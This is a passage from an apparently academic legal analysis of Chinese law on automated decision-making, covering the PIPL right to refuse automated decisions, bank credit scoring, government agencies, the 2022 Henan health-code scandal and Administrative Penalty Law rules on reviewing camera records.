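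The law does not name human review as one of these safeguards, but a bank whose program refuses thousands of loans would find it difficult to explain how its safeguards match the risk if no customer can reach a person. The bank does not have to publish the assessment or give Li a copy, so regulators and auditors are the most likely to question a poor one.

Article 54 requires handlers to audit their compliance regularly. Under Article 64, a regulator may demand an audit by an outside professional body if it finds a serious risk or if a security incident has occurred. Separate management measures govern these audits. In April 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, began consulting on a practical guide that divides an audit into preparation, execution, reporting, correction and archiving, according to Gong, Luo and Dong (2025), in *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection*.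 An audit could reveal that a bank has no working procedure for objections, but it would not normally reopen an individual loan decision.

The penalties for breaching the PIPL are much heavier than those for breaching the opt-out requirement in the E-Commerce Law. In serious cases, Article 66 allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. Responsible managers can face fines of up to 1 million yuan.

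### The national standard and the rule for banks

TC260 has also produced a national standard on automated decisions that use personal information. It consulted on a draft from 16 August to 15 October 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on draft standards* (2023). The final version, *GB/T 45392-2025* (2025), appeared on 28 March 2025 and took effect on 1 October that year. Hong Yanqing, Tian Shen and Ge Xin are listed first among its many drafters. The participating organisations include Ant, Alibaba, Baidu and Douyin, whose businesses rely on such decisions.

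The standard divides the process into two steps. A program first generates features, which are conclusions about a person such as their financial or credit status, and then uses them to make a decision. In Li's case, the score belongs to the first step and the refusal to the second. This division helps an assessor locate a mistake, because a correct rule can still produce a wrong refusal if the score is wrong.

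Human intervention has its own clause, 7.4, in the chapter on algorithm security. Clause 9.3 covers the rights of individuals, and clause 10.2 contains special requirements for credit and insurance assessments. Human intervention is thus treated as part of making an algorithm safe, separate from what the person affected can demand. The clause headings do not establish that Li can have a person review her refusal. The document is a recommended standard, so it could not give her an enforceable right in any case, though a regulator or court could use it as evidence of good practice.

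The financial regulator's guiding opinions of June 2026 are more specific. Item 22 requires a bank to include a human review step (人工复核节点) when it uses an AI model for a key decision that concerns customers' rights or has a substantial financial effect. The bank must also keep the original data, the model's reasoning path and a record of the thresholds the case triggered. If a model in a high-risk use is not explainable enough, it may only assist, and a person must make the final decision.

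This is better for Li than the PIPL in one important respect, because the bank must provide the review step whether or not she objects. The records would also help show whether the clerk did more than click a button. But the guiding opinions do not specify how much time or authority the reviewer needs, or whether the review must happen before the customer receives the result.

They also have a lower legal rank than the PIPL. The regulator supervises the duty they impose, but customers get no right of their own to demand the review. The document is addressed to banks, insurers and certain other financial institutions, and it does not name small-loan companies. If Li had applied to one of those, she might have only Article 24(3) to rely on.

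### Taking the handler to court

Article 50 lets people sue when a handler rejects their request to exercise a right under the PIPL. When Standing Committee members discussed the third draft on 17 August 2021, some asked for an explicit right to go to court. The committee responsible for the text recommended adding one in a report dated 19 August, and the law passed the next day.

Li therefore has to ask the bank first. If it rejects her request, it must give reasons, and she can sue. If it never answers, the lack of a deadline for replying becomes a serious problem, because she must persuade the court that silence amounts to a rejection. She can complain to a regulator in the meantime, and Article 65 requires the regulator to deal with the complaint promptly and tell her the outcome.

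She could also claim damages under Article 69 if the bank infringed her rights and caused her loss. She must prove the infringement and the harm, but the bank must prove that it was not at fault, which helps her because she cannot see inside its systems. If a careful loan officer would also have refused her, the lack of human review may have caused her no loss that a court can measure.

Duan and colleagues expected lawsuits over personal information to increase sharply after the law took effect, but there appears to be no reported private-sector judgment that enforces the right to refuse. Wang Menglu cites a dispute between two Chinese video companies, iQIYI and ByteDance, in which a Beijing court held that a platform using recommendation technology owed a higher duty of care over its users' infringements. The case did not involve a request for a human decision.

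Court staff have found even the right to an explanation difficult to apply. In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* (2024), Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen of the people's court in Shanghai's Changning district describe Article 24(3) as relatively vague and say the lack of specific rules has left courts without consistent standards for reviewing explanations. They propose that judges consider whether the impact was significant, whether the content of the explanation was lawful and reasonable, whether it was detailed enough for the setting, and what liability follows under ordinary civil law. They designed this test for explanations, so it does not settle what a court should order when a bank has fully explained its refusal but still will not have a person make the decision.

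## Whether government agencies are bound by the right to refuse

A police force that records number plates is a handler of personal information, just as a bank is. No article of the PIPL expressly lets people refuse an agency's automated decision, but its text supports the view that they can if the decision meets the conditions in Article 24(3). It is less clear what a refusal would achieve and who would make an agency respect it.

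### The argument from Article 33

Under Article 33, the PIPL applies to state organs (国家机关), including government agencies, whenever they process personal information. Where the law's special section on state organs has its own rule, that rule applies instead. The section contains only four other articles:

- Article 34 confines agencies to the powers and procedures in laws and administrative regulations, and to what their statutory duties require.
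- Article 35 obliges them to notify people, unless secrecy rules apply or notice would obstruct their duties.
- Article 36 requires them to store the data in China and carry out a security assessment before sending any of it abroad.
- Article 37 extends these rules to organisations that laws or regulations authorise to manage public affairs.

None of these articles concerns automated decisions, so Wang Xixin infers that Article 24 applies to agencies too, including its rights to an explanation and to refuse. He writes that, in theory, agencies face the same requirements as private organisations.

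Other parts of the official text support his inference. Article 24 has no exception for agencies, but the legislature wrote exceptions elsewhere when it wanted to spare them a duty. For example, Article 45 limits people's access to their data where Article 35 allows an agency to withhold notice, and under Article 72, other laws on government statistics and archives take precedence.

In *个人信息权的体系化解释*, Wang Qinghua 汪庆华 (2022) argues from the constitution that the PIPL is public law and restrains the state as well as companies. Late in the drafting, the legislature added the words "in accordance with the Constitution" to Article 1, which the earlier Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law lack. The legislature also adopted a single set of rules for state and non-state handlers, with a short special section, rather than the separate rules one scholar had proposed. This makes it difficult to treat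 Article 24 as a rule for businesses alone.

Chinese agencies typically hire technology companies to develop their algorithms, as local governments did with Alibaba and Tencent for the health codes. If the company only processes data on the agency's behalf, the agency remains the handler, as Li's bank did, and must still respond to a refusal.

### Duties that need no consent

An agency could object that Article 13 lets it process personal information without consent when its statutory duties require this. For example, a driver cannot stop the police from reading his number plate. The agency might argue that if he cannot refuse the processing, he cannot refuse the decision either.

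This argument confuses the use of data with the way a decision is made. Article 13 also lets a bank process data without consent when a contract with the customer requires it, but this does not take away loan applicants' right to refuse. In *自动化行政中的个人信息治理*, Wang Mingmin 王明敏 (2024) separates the two issues, holding that statutory duty is the legal basis for government data processing and that people also have a right not to be bound by automated decisions.

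Article 44 gives the agency a better argument. It grants people a general right to restrict or refuse the processing of their information, unless laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise. An agency could argue that the right in Article 24(3) is an instance of this general right and has the same exception. If so, a statute or State Council regulation that authorised fully automated decisions would override the right to refuse, but a ministry rule or local circular would not. Most of the detailed rules on automated administration are at those lower levels.

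A second objection is that nobody can refuse to be regulated. Li could take her loan application to another bank, but a driver cannot choose a different police force. But Article 24(3) gives people the right to refuse a decision made "only through automated decision making", in the English translation in the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). It does not let them reject the outcome, so offenders could not use it to cancel their penalties, and the driver must still accept that the police will decide.

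People's lack of choice when dealing with a government agency is also a good reason to give them the right to refuse. Weng argues that automated administration needs this right to offset the imbalance between an agency's power and the rights of the people it governs.

### A provision written with businesses in mind

The drafting history offers less support for applying Article 24 to agencies. When Liu Junchen, a deputy head of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the first draft in October 2020, he spoke of companies, institutions and even individuals that misused personal information out of commercial and other interests. The later changes to the article that the drafting reports describe also concerned commerce. In April 2021 the drafters added the opt-out from personalised marketing. That August they added the ban on unreasonable price differences, in response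 to complaints about platforms that use data to overcharge regular customers (大数据杀熟).

None of the drafting reports printed with the official text connects automated decisions with agencies, so the legislature may never have thought about police software. But this doesn't mean it excluded such software. The first two paragraphs of Article 24 refer to trading conditions and commercial marketing, but the third does not mention commerce. Liu's speech also introduced the special section on state organs, so the drafters did consider which rules to vary for agencies.

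### A threshold or a compromise

Zhang Qingbo 张青波, a law professor at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, accepts in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (2025) that people can use Article 24(3) against agencies, but he would limit when they can do so. He would bar algorithms from making some decisions, notably those on administrative detention and those that involve discretion. For other decisions, the agency would have to tell people beforehand that an automated system would decide, and they could refuse only if the effect on them passed a certain threshold.

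Zhang gives three examples of decisions above the "significant impact" threshold: one that costs the person more than a certain amount, one that makes it impossible to continue a business, and one that restricts the person's work in an occupation. These are more specific than the statute, though Zhang names no sum. A red health code that confines someone at home fits none of them. Zhang might class it with detention, as a decision a machine should not make alone.

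People below the threshold could still reach a human under Zhang's scheme. Anyone putting a defence to the automated system could demand to deal with an official instead. The official would have to re-examine the facts, reasons and evidence the person had raised, and either change the decision or give specific reasons for rejecting the defence. If someone entitled to a hearing asked for one, the system would automatically hand the case to staff.

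For small penalties this would be more useful than the right to refuse, because a driver would not have to prove that his fine was significant. It would also give the official something specific to review, such as the driver's claim that an ambulance forced him across the line.

Zhang would not apply the threshold to explanations. The Administrative Penalty Law already requires agencies to tell people the facts, reasons and legal basis before imposing a penalty, and the Administrative Licensing Law requires them to give reasons when they refuse a permit. He infers that an agency should explain its algorithm whenever an automated decision harms someone, even slightly. He is more cautious about human supervision because it takes time, and he thinks agencies should not introduce it everywhere.

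Weng, writing in the journal *财经法学*, favours a compromise between prohibiting automated decisions and giving individuals a right to refuse them. Under such a compromise, for example, officials might decide from the outset whether to close a business but review smaller cases only if someone objects.

Weng would also apply the right in more situations and make it fit better with other rules, but he treats the meaning of "significant impact" as unsettled. Agencies do not have to follow either scholar. Until a court or the legislature defines the phrase, an agency, like a bank, will be the first to judge whether its own decision had a significant impact.

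### Whether a 200-yuan fine is significant

A single fine of 200 yuan probably does not have a significant impact. Drivers can settle it on an app, and it does not close a business or put anyone out of work. The Chinese text has no equivalent of "may" in the English phrase "may have a significant impact", so the translation might suggest a lower bar than the original sets.

Repeated fines are harder to judge. Suppose a driver passes a badly signed junction ten times before the first notice reaches him, and receives ten fines of 200 yuan. The police could assess each decision separately and find none significant. A court might instead consider the total of 2,000 yuan, especially if the same mistake led to all ten fines.

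His case would be stronger if he drove for a living and the violations put his licence at risk. But officers handle the suspension or loss of a licence themselves, so a machine would not have made that decision alone. In traffic enforcement, the decisions with the greatest impact are therefore the least likely to be fully automated.

Two other conditions would be hard to meet even if the fine were large. Someone has to check the camera's record, so the police can argue that the decision is not solely automated. A red-light camera also records where a car was at a particular moment, not the driver's habits or credit, so the fine may fall outside the definition in Article 73. The definition's list of examples is open-ended, so a court could extend it to a single act of driving, but a program that rates someone's risk of infection fits the definition much better.

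### What an agency must do after a refusal

If someone validly refuses an automated decision, an official should decide the case. Article 24(3) does not expressly require this, but otherwise nobody would decide the case, and any offender could avoid a penalty by objecting. The police still have a duty to deal with the violation, so an objection can only change how they decide.

This duty gives a permit applicant an advantage over Li, whose bank does not have to lend to anyone and could close her file after she objected. An agency has to decide any proper application it receives, so an applicant who successfully refuses an automatic rejection should get a new decision from an official, though it may be another rejection.

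The effect of a refusal is much less clear once the agency has issued a penalty, because nothing in Article 24(3) cancels the penalty automatically. A driver is therefore better off objecting before he pays. The traffic police's self-service system already lets him stop partway through and return the case to officers, which has much the same effect as a refusal under the PIPL but doesn't require him to show that the fine was significant.

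People can object in time only if they know that a program is judging them. Article 35 lets an agency withhold notice when giving it would obstruct the agency's duties. This makes sense for a covert investigation, but if agencies interpreted the exception broadly, many people would never have a chance to refuse. Zhang proposes that agencies regularly publish a list of the decisions they automate, with reasons for each, and respond publicly to comments. Such a list would help people the agency had not notified individually.

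### Correction by a superior

Under Article 68, when a state organ fails to meet its PIPL duties, its superior or a department responsible for protecting personal information orders it to correct the failure. The managers and other staff directly responsible face disciplinary sanctions. The article does not provide for fines like those that companies face.

If the police ignore a valid refusal, the driver can complain to a department responsible for protecting personal information, but Article 68 does not entitle him to a correction order. He could also sue, though lawsuits in this area are scarce. Wang Qinghua classifies such a case against a state organ as administrative litigation.

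The superior agency may have caused the problem. If someone had complained about the fixed fines in Zhuhai, the local police's provincial superiors would have had to correct their own software. Unlike the local police, they could have fixed the fault for every city at once if they were willing to act, but they would also have had to admit that their system was unlawful.

Supervision by a data protection department is not fully independent either. Under Article 60, the Cyberspace Administration coordinates supervision, while ministries and local government departments supervise within their own fields. The department that examines a complaint may therefore have close ties to the agency complained about, or even use the same system.

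### The Henan health codes

The 2022 health-code scandal in Henan tested how the authorities respond when officials misuse personal information. On 18 April that year, four rural banks in the province shut down their online services, citing system upgrades. They then stopped withdrawals at the counter, saying they were cooperating with police investigations into a financial crime related to a shareholder of one of the banks, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*.

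In June, depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Several told Luo (2022), a reporter for Fortune, that their health codes were green when they left home but turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station. Red codes, meant for infected people and their close contacts, required quarantine and restricted access to transport and public places, so they kept depositors from protesting outside the local banking regulator.

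People who had not travelled also received red codes. A depositor in Qingdao who was planning a trip found on 11 June that her Zhengzhou code had turned red. A week later her Qingdao code also turned red, though she had not left the city. On 14 June a depositor in Zhengzhou and four relatives registered in the same household had red codes. Their codes turned green again that day, after intensive media coverage.

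Zhengzhou's discipline inspection authorities announced an investigation on 17 June (Cao, *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud*, 2022) and published their findings five days later. Of the 1,317 depositors who had received red codes, 446 had scanned venue codes in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned Zhengzhou venue codes that other people sent them (Global Times, *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*, 2022).

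Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin ran the department for social control in the city's epidemic headquarters. The investigators found that the two had decided on the red codes without authorisation and told three others to carry out the decision. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* lists the punishments.

| Person | Position | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of the social control department and a senior official in the city's Party commission for political and legal affairs | Dismissal from Party and government posts |
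| Zhang Linlin | Deputy head of the department and head of the city's Communist Youth League | Serious Party warning and demotion |
| Zhao Yong | Official responsible for maintaining social stability | Demerit |
| Chen Chong | Official responsible for managing health codes | Serious demerit |
| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of Zhengzhou Big Data Development, a company | Demerit |

Wang Xixin writes that only a few low-ranking officials were demoted, which is not quite accurate. Feng lost a senior post in the city, and Zhang was the only one of the five who was demoted.

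The investigators found that the five had violated Henan's rules on managing health codes and changing the codes' colour. The authorities punished them under the Party's disciplinary rules and the Law on Administrative Discipline for Public Officials, a 2020 statute on sanctions for people who exercise public power. China Daily's account of the findings does not mention the PIPL, which had by then been in force for more than seven months.

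Article 6 of the PIPL requires handlers to process personal information for a clear and reasonable purpose, and Article 34 limits agencies to the processing their statutory duties require. Using a disease-control system to keep bank customers away from a protest violated both. The pandemic did not excuse this, because Liu had stressed when presenting the first draft that handlers must follow the law even in a public health emergency.

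The findings also did not establish how the officials had obtained the bank customers' details. Chen Zhi, a Shanghai lawyer, told Sixth Tone that the outcome so far was "an intra-party punishment" and that legal accountability would depend on further investigation. A week earlier, a legal expert had suggested that the officials might have broken criminal law, according to Caixin's *Did Henan Authorities Abuse Virus Controls to Stymie Swindled Bank Depositors?* (2022).

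The right to refuse would not have helped the depositors much, because two officials had made the decision themselves. A depositor could not tell from her phone whether a program or an official had turned her code red. If she had asked the epidemic headquarters for human review, her request might have gone to the department that had ordered the red codes. She needed to know the reason for the code and have someone outside that department check it. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, quoted in China Digital Times, criticised the system for being opaque and giving people few effective ways to appeal.

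Human review therefore protects people only if the reviewer is independent of whoever may have interfered with the result. A record of every manual change would also help, because it would show the reviewer who changed a code and when.

Wang Xixin thought the outcome made the PIPL seem "more or less powerless" against the state. In *Local Politics in the Age of Automated Decision-Making in China*, Yu and Zeuthen call the disciplining of the local culprits "performative". Their criticism is fair in that no authority appears to have used the PIPL in the best-known case of its kind. But applying Article 68 would probably have led to a similar result, since it provides only for correction and discipline. The 1,317 depositors would have had to bring separate claims for compensation.

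The punishments also did not stop the red codes. More depositors' codes turned red in early July, and an official on the city's hotline confirmed that the authorities had received such reports, according to Feng Hao's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (2022). Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that many depositors said their codes turned green immediately after they called the hotline, which led to more speculation about how the city was using the system.

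## The rule on electronic surveillance records in the Administrative Penalty Law

Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law binds every agency that uses surveillance equipment to establish violations. It applies whether or not anyone objects, unlike the PIPL's right to refuse, which helps only people who know that a program is being used to judge them and who object. The article's three paragraphs cover the equipment, the record and the person accused. The 2021 revision added the whole article, according to the Shantou city government's *《行政处罚法》新旧条文对照表*, a table of the old and new provisions.

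### Vetting the equipment

If a county's traffic police want to use a camera at a junction to catch drivers who cross a solid line, the camera must go through legal and technical vetting (法制和技术审核) under the first paragraph of Article 41. The vetting must ensure that the camera meets the relevant standards, stands in a reasonable place and is clearly marked. The police must also publish its location, according to the official English text of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021).

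The article does not define technical or legal vetting. On an ordinary reading, technical vetting means checking that the camera works, and legal vetting means checking that the police may use it in that place for that purpose. The article also does not specify how often the vetting happens or who does it, so an agency can apparently vet its own cameras.

A camera that passed vetting can still fail later. Guangdong's justice department (广东省司法厅, 2021) therefore tells agencies, in its guidance on the new law, *新行政处罚法理解与适用工作指引*, to also do routine maintenance. Yu Lingyun thinks that if a driver disputes a reading, a valid calibration certificate is not enough, and the police should produce their maintenance and testing records, especially the latest one.

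Yu also interprets "reasonable" siting broadly. Siting should take account of accidents, congestion, the distance between cameras, and whether nearby lane markings and crossings make sense. Even a perfectly calibrated camera would therefore fail this test if it were above a junction with bad lane markings.

### The legal basis for using a camera

The first paragraph covers agencies that use equipment "in accordance with laws and administrative regulations" (依照法律、行政法规规定). This could mean that an agency needs a national law or a State Council regulation authorizing its cameras. If so, a city bureau could not rely on its own working provisions to film street traders.

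Li Qing 李晴 (2023) prefers a looser reading in *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, a study of what entitles agencies to automate. Article 26 of the PIPL allows cameras in public places if they are necessary for public security, carry prominent signs and comply with "relevant state provisions". Li Qing argues that the two laws should mean the same thing, so local regulations, ministry rules and local government rules could also authorise cameras. Li Qing also argues that stricter control would hold back digital government.

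The wording of the Administrative Penalty Law counts against this. When the legislature wanted to include lower-level sources, it wrote "laws, regulations and rules" (法律、法规、规章), as in Article 4. In Article 41 it named only laws and administrative regulations. The official English text obscures this difference because it often translates the general term for regulations (法规), which includes local ones, as "administrative regulations".

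Other scholars wanted tighter control. Li Qing cites Peking University professor Shen Kui's August 2020 suggestions on the draft law as an example of the view that surveillance equipment needs specific authorisation. The adopted text does not require this. It mentions the legal basis only in passing, when describing which agencies must have their equipment vetted, and does not specify what happens if an agency has none.

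The consequences of skipping the vetting are also unclear. Article 41 excludes records that the agency has not reviewed, but it does not expressly exclude records from an unvetted camera or one whose location the police never published. A driver could argue that such a record is evidence obtained by illegal means, which Article 46 excludes, or that the penalty is void under Article 38, though Article 38 requires a major and obvious breach of procedure. Article 76 is easier to apply, but it only provides for a higher body to order a correction and discipline those responsible.

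### The State Council's follow-up notice

Four months after the revised law took effect, the State Council issued instructions for applying it. Point 8 of its notice of 15 November 2021, *关于进一步贯彻实施〈中华人民共和国行政处罚法〉的通知*, concerns surveillance equipment. It repeats that equipment must meet the standards, stand in a reasonable place and carry clear markings, and adds several rules that Article 41 lacks:

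- Agencies must not unlawfully make the people they regulate pay for the equipment.
- They must not let private operators install equipment and collect the fines, directly or indirectly.
- They must not punish someone because equipment malfunctioned, unless there is evidence that the person was at fault, for example by damaging it or falsifying its data.
- They must regularly analyse the penalties that rest on surveillance records.
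- They must strictly limit how they use the information the equipment collects.

The ban on private operators removes an incentive to put cameras wherever they will catch the most people. The same notice forbids targets for fines and bars agencies from using the number of penalties as a main measure of performance.

The required analysis of penalties could reveal problems that a single record would not show. If a camera catches 3,000 drivers a month crossing the same line, each photograph may be good evidence, but the line may be in the wrong place. Under the notice, agencies are to look for the cause of frequent violations in one area and, where necessary, change how they manage that area instead of continuing to issue fines.

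Point 8 does not mention the review of individual records or settle who should vet the equipment. The document is a notice, so it ranks below an administrative regulation. It can direct agencies' work, but it is a weaker basis for a driver's claim than Article 41.

### Reviewing the record

The second paragraph of Article 41 requires the equipment's records of violations to be true, clear, complete and accurate. The agency must review whether the content meets these requirements (the record review, 审核). A record that has not passed this review "shall not be used as the evidence for an administrative penalty".

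The law does not define the four qualities. In the case of the solid line, a clear record would show a legible number plate, and a complete one would show the car before, during and after the crossing. An accurate record would have the right time and place. A true record would be unaltered and show what really happened, which is the hardest quality to judge from a picture.

The exclusion covers records that the agency reviewed and found inadequate, as well as records it did not review at all. The police cannot defend an unreviewed photograph by showing later that it was flawless, because it was not usable evidence when they imposed the fine.

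Article 41 excludes the record but does not automatically cancel the penalty. If an officer also saw the car cross the line, the police could rely on the officer's account. But a camera fine usually has no other supporting evidence, and Article 40 forbids a penalty when the evidence is insufficient, so excluding the photograph would normally end the case.

Article 47 should make it easier to prove that a review never took place. It requires agencies to document the whole penalty process, including review, in text, audio or video and to archive the records. An agency that claims to have reviewed a photograph should therefore be able to show when it did so.

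### Notice and a chance to respond

Under the third paragraph, the agency must promptly tell the person what violation it has recorded. It must use information technology or other means to make it easy for them to look up the record, give their account and defend themselves. It must not restrict these rights, openly or in disguise. An app that let drivers pay a fine in two taps but made them travel to another city to object could well be a disguised restriction.

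Even when the camera takes a clear photograph and the police read the number plate correctly, the wrong person can be fined. If someone has copied a car's plate, the fine will go to the owner of the genuine one. Yu cites an earlier complaint by the scholar Mao Mingchen that agencies usually made such owners prove their innocence, which was extremely difficult. Article 45, like the former law, requires the agency to check the facts and evidence a person puts forward and to accept them if they hold up.

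The law does not say how many days "promptly" (及时) allows. Until 2020 the Ministry of Public Security's rules allowed the police to notify drivers but did not require it. The ministry then introduced the five-day limit. Yu still finds this too slow for some violations. Under the Road Traffic Safety Law, a driver who moves an illegally parked car after a verbal warning pays no fine, but a driver who gets a message days later has no chance to avoid the fine this way.

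The delay is partly because staff need time to review the photographs. Yu proposes sending two messages. The first would go out automatically at about the moment of capture, before any review, and would serve only as a warning. If the driver then moved his car, the system would not record a violation. The second would follow the review and count as the formal notice.

This would give drivers a faster warning without letting unreviewed records become evidence. Some first messages would reach people who had done nothing wrong. Yu accepts this because the message imposes no penalty.

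### From Article 114 to Article 41

Traffic cameras identify cars more reliably than they identify drivers, so Article 114 of the Road Traffic Safety Law of 2003 allows the police to use camera records to punish a car's owner or manager. On Yu's reading, the police should punish the driver instead if they can identify the driver. Yu explains the owner's liability as a presumption that the owner was driving, which the owner can rebut by showing that someone else was. The legislature has amended the law three times since 2003 without changing this article.

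The official commentary on the Administrative Penalty Law, edited by Xu Anbiao of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, treats Article 41 as extending Article 114 of the Road Traffic Safety Law to other fields. Li Qing, who cites the commentary, calls this a misreading because Article 114 determines whom the police may punish, while Article 41 concerns the conditions for using electronic surveillance equipment. Li Qing finds the real basis for traffic cameras in Article 7 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which encourages but does not require the use of technology.

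Li Qing reads the wording correctly, but the history supports the commentary. Article 41 took its content from lower-level traffic rules that developed around Article 114, beginning with the ministry's procedural rules of 2004. Those traffic rules covered equipment standards, siting, signs and the publication of locations, as well as the checking of records.

Article 41 did not adopt the presumption against vehicle owners. If a city bureau films a lorry dumping rubble, it can use the reviewed recording as evidence. But unless another law lets it presume that the lorry's owner was driving, it must establish who committed the violation.

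### What the drafts contained

The Legislative Affairs Commission began work on the revision in 2018 and circulated a draft for comment in October 2019. Xu presented the first formal draft to the Standing Committee in June 2020. His speech, *《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》解读*, lists the regulation of off-site enforcement among the changes to penalty procedure. The draft already required surveillance equipment to pass legal and technical vetting, be reasonably placed and clearly marked, and have its locations published.

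Xu added that the draft contained "corresponding provisions" on the content of records and on making them easy for people to look up. He did not mention a ban on unreviewed records, and his phrase is too general to show whether the draft had one. The Standing Committee received the second draft on 13 October 2020. The Zhengzhou Evening News (郑州晚报), in *行政处罚法修订草案二审* (2020), reported changes to the powers of townships and local legislatures but did not mention surveillance. The exclusion rule was in the text that the Standing Committee adopted on 22 January 2021, but neither account shows which draft introduced it.

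Xu also gave no specific reason for such a rule. The most likely one is that the equipment was unreliable. Yu describes systems that lost data during uploading, produced images too blurred to identify a car immediately, or failed to capture the whole violation. The police could fine the car's owner based on the record, so an undetected error would harm someone who might not have been there.

The same bill also contained a possible model for the rule. Xu's speech describes a ban on issuing certain serious penalties if the decision had not undergone legal review or had failed it. The exclusion rule in Article 41 has almost the same form, but it bars the use of evidence that has not been reviewed or has failed review. This resemblance does not prove that one provision inspired the other, but it shows that the drafters were already making later steps depend on earlier checks.

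### Whether a person must do the review

Article 41 requires "administrative organs" (行政机关) to review the records but does not specify that a human must do it. An agency could therefore claim that it complies with the law by having a second program check the camera's records.

Shi Lidong reads the provision as requiring human review. Yu attributes the need for a person to the current state of the technology, and expects that need to disappear once software can filter out faulty records with an error rate close to zero. He wrote this after Article 41 was adopted. He did not treat the article as an obstacle, and thinks it leaves considerable room for artificial intelligence in enforcement.

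Other articles give Yu's position some support. Article 58 requires legal review by "a person responsible for legal review", and Article 57 gives certain decisions to the person in charge of the agency, so the legislature evidently knew how to require human involvement explicitly. The four qualities in Article 41 are also largely technical. A program can check, for example, whether a number plate is legible.

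But this argument would also apply to Article 45, which requires the "administrative organ" to hear the accused person fully and does not name an official either. The same sentence was in the previous law, and it would be odd to conclude that the legislature had authorised a machine to do the listening. Chinese statutes commonly impose duties on an agency on the assumption that its staff will carry them out.

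The history of Article 41 favours Shi, because the traffic rules behind it required manual review and Xu's speech does not suggest that the legislature wanted to relax this practice. Article 42 also requires qualified officers to carry out penalties, which is hard to reconcile with a process in which machines both gather and approve the evidence. The better reading of the current law is therefore that it requires human review, although a court could reject that reading without contradicting any express words.

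Whether a program could replace the human reviewer depends on the purpose of the review. If the review only removes bad photographs, a program that does this better than a person would protect drivers better. But if it is also meant to have someone outside the automated system check the record before a citizen is penalized, a person would still be needed however few errors the program made. The exclusion rule is consistent with both purposes.

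Even a very low error rate would produce many mistakes in a large system. If cameras produce a million records and software wrongly passes one in a thousand, 1,000 people will receive unfounded notices. Human reviewers also make mistakes, so this does not show which method is better. But to know the software's error rate, an agency would have to compare its results with those of a more reliable method, which would probably mean having people carefully check at least a sample.

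The dispute matters most for mixed systems. Suppose software approves 95 per cent of the records and sends the other 5 per cent to officials. On Shi's reading, nobody has reviewed the 95 per cent, so the agency cannot use those records as evidence. On Yu's reading, such a system could be lawful once the software is good enough.

Whether Article 41 requires human review also determines who can change the practice. According to Yu, Article 19 of the ministry's 2020 procedural rules already requires the traffic police to review manually. The ministry could abolish that requirement by amending its own rules only if Article 41 does not impose it too. In that case, an agency in a field with no such rule could already try automatic review. Guangdong's guidance would not prevent this, because it repeats the duty to review without specifying who must perform it.

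### Who may act as the reviewer

If human review were required, the reviewer would not necessarily have to be a police officer. There were too few officers to handle the volume of records, and some forces hired members of the public to help. Yu defends using auxiliary staff under police direction. He argues that selecting and checking records only prepares the case, so it does not alter anyone's rights. If a reviewer makes a mistake, the driver can still object before the police decide on the penalty.

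Article 41 weakens this defence because the review now has a legal effect of its own. The police can use a record as evidence for a fine only after it has been reviewed, so it is difficult to describe the review as clerical work with no bearing on the driver's position. Yet the article sets no qualification for the reviewer, and Article 42 applies only if checking a record counts as carrying out a penalty. The law is stricter about the legal review of serious decisions, requiring first-time reviewers to have passed the national legal examination.

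### Evidence for penalties, and nothing else

Article 41 does not require anyone to consider the fine itself once a photograph has passed review. Li Qing notes that the article covers collecting evidence with cameras and sensors but not issuing penalties automatically on a platform.

The reviewer's decision that a record is good enough does not settle whether the driver deserves a penalty. Article 33 forbids a penalty for a minor violation that the person promptly corrected and that caused no harm. It also forbids penalizing people who can prove that they were not at fault, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. A photograph may not show whether either exemption applies. According to Yu, the traffic platform had no option for reducing or waiving a penalty.

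Yu does not think drivers lose much by this, because police forces use fixed scales that match each violation with a penalty, and an officer at the roadside also enters a code and selects the corresponding amount. This is a fair description of routine fines, but the officer can hear the driver's explanation before entering the code, for example that the driver was making way for an ambulance.

Article 41 is also limited to administrative penalties, which Article 9 lists as warnings, fines, confiscation, restrictions on licences or business, detention and any others that laws and administrative regulations prescribe. An agency that used a camera to decide who qualifies for a benefit would not have to review the recording under Article 41. The article does not prevent an agency from acting on an unreviewed alert in other ways. If a sensor at a factory reports excessive emissions, officials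 can go there at once and collect evidence themselves.

The scope of "electronic monitoring equipment" is less certain. Cameras, radar and emission sensors clearly count. Tax software that identifies a missing return and calculates a fine is harder to classify, since it works with files the authority already holds. A taxpayer could argue that the software detects violations just as a camera does. But duties such as marking the equipment and publishing its location make little sense for a program in a tax office, so the legislature probably had physical devices in mind.

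### The law's other human steps

Several other articles presuppose that people handle penalty cases. Most of the steps they describe belong to the ordinary procedure, and few apply in the summary procedure used for most camera fines.

| Step | Article | In the summary procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified officers, at least two unless a law provides otherwise | 42 | No general exemption |
| Withdrawal of officers with a conflict of interest | 43 | Still applies |
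| Telling the person about the planned penalty and hearing their defence | 44, 45 | Still applies |
| Full investigation | 54 | Falls away |
| Decision by the head of the agency, or jointly by its leaders in complex or grave cases | 57 | Falls away |
| Legal review of certain decisions | 58 | Falls away |
| Hearing on request | 63 to 65 | Does not arise for such small fines |

In the ordinary procedure, several people take part in a serious case. Suppose an agency wants to revoke a company's licence. Officers investigate, and the company has five working days after learning of its right to a hearing to demand one. Someone other than the investigator presides over the hearing, and the agency must base its decision on the transcript. If the case directly concerns the company's major rights and interests, a legal reviewer must then approve the decision before the head of the agency makes it.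 Legal review is also compulsory when a major public interest is at stake, or when a case is complicated and involves several legal relationships. When the agency's leaders must decide jointly, Guangdong's guidance requires at least two of them to take part.

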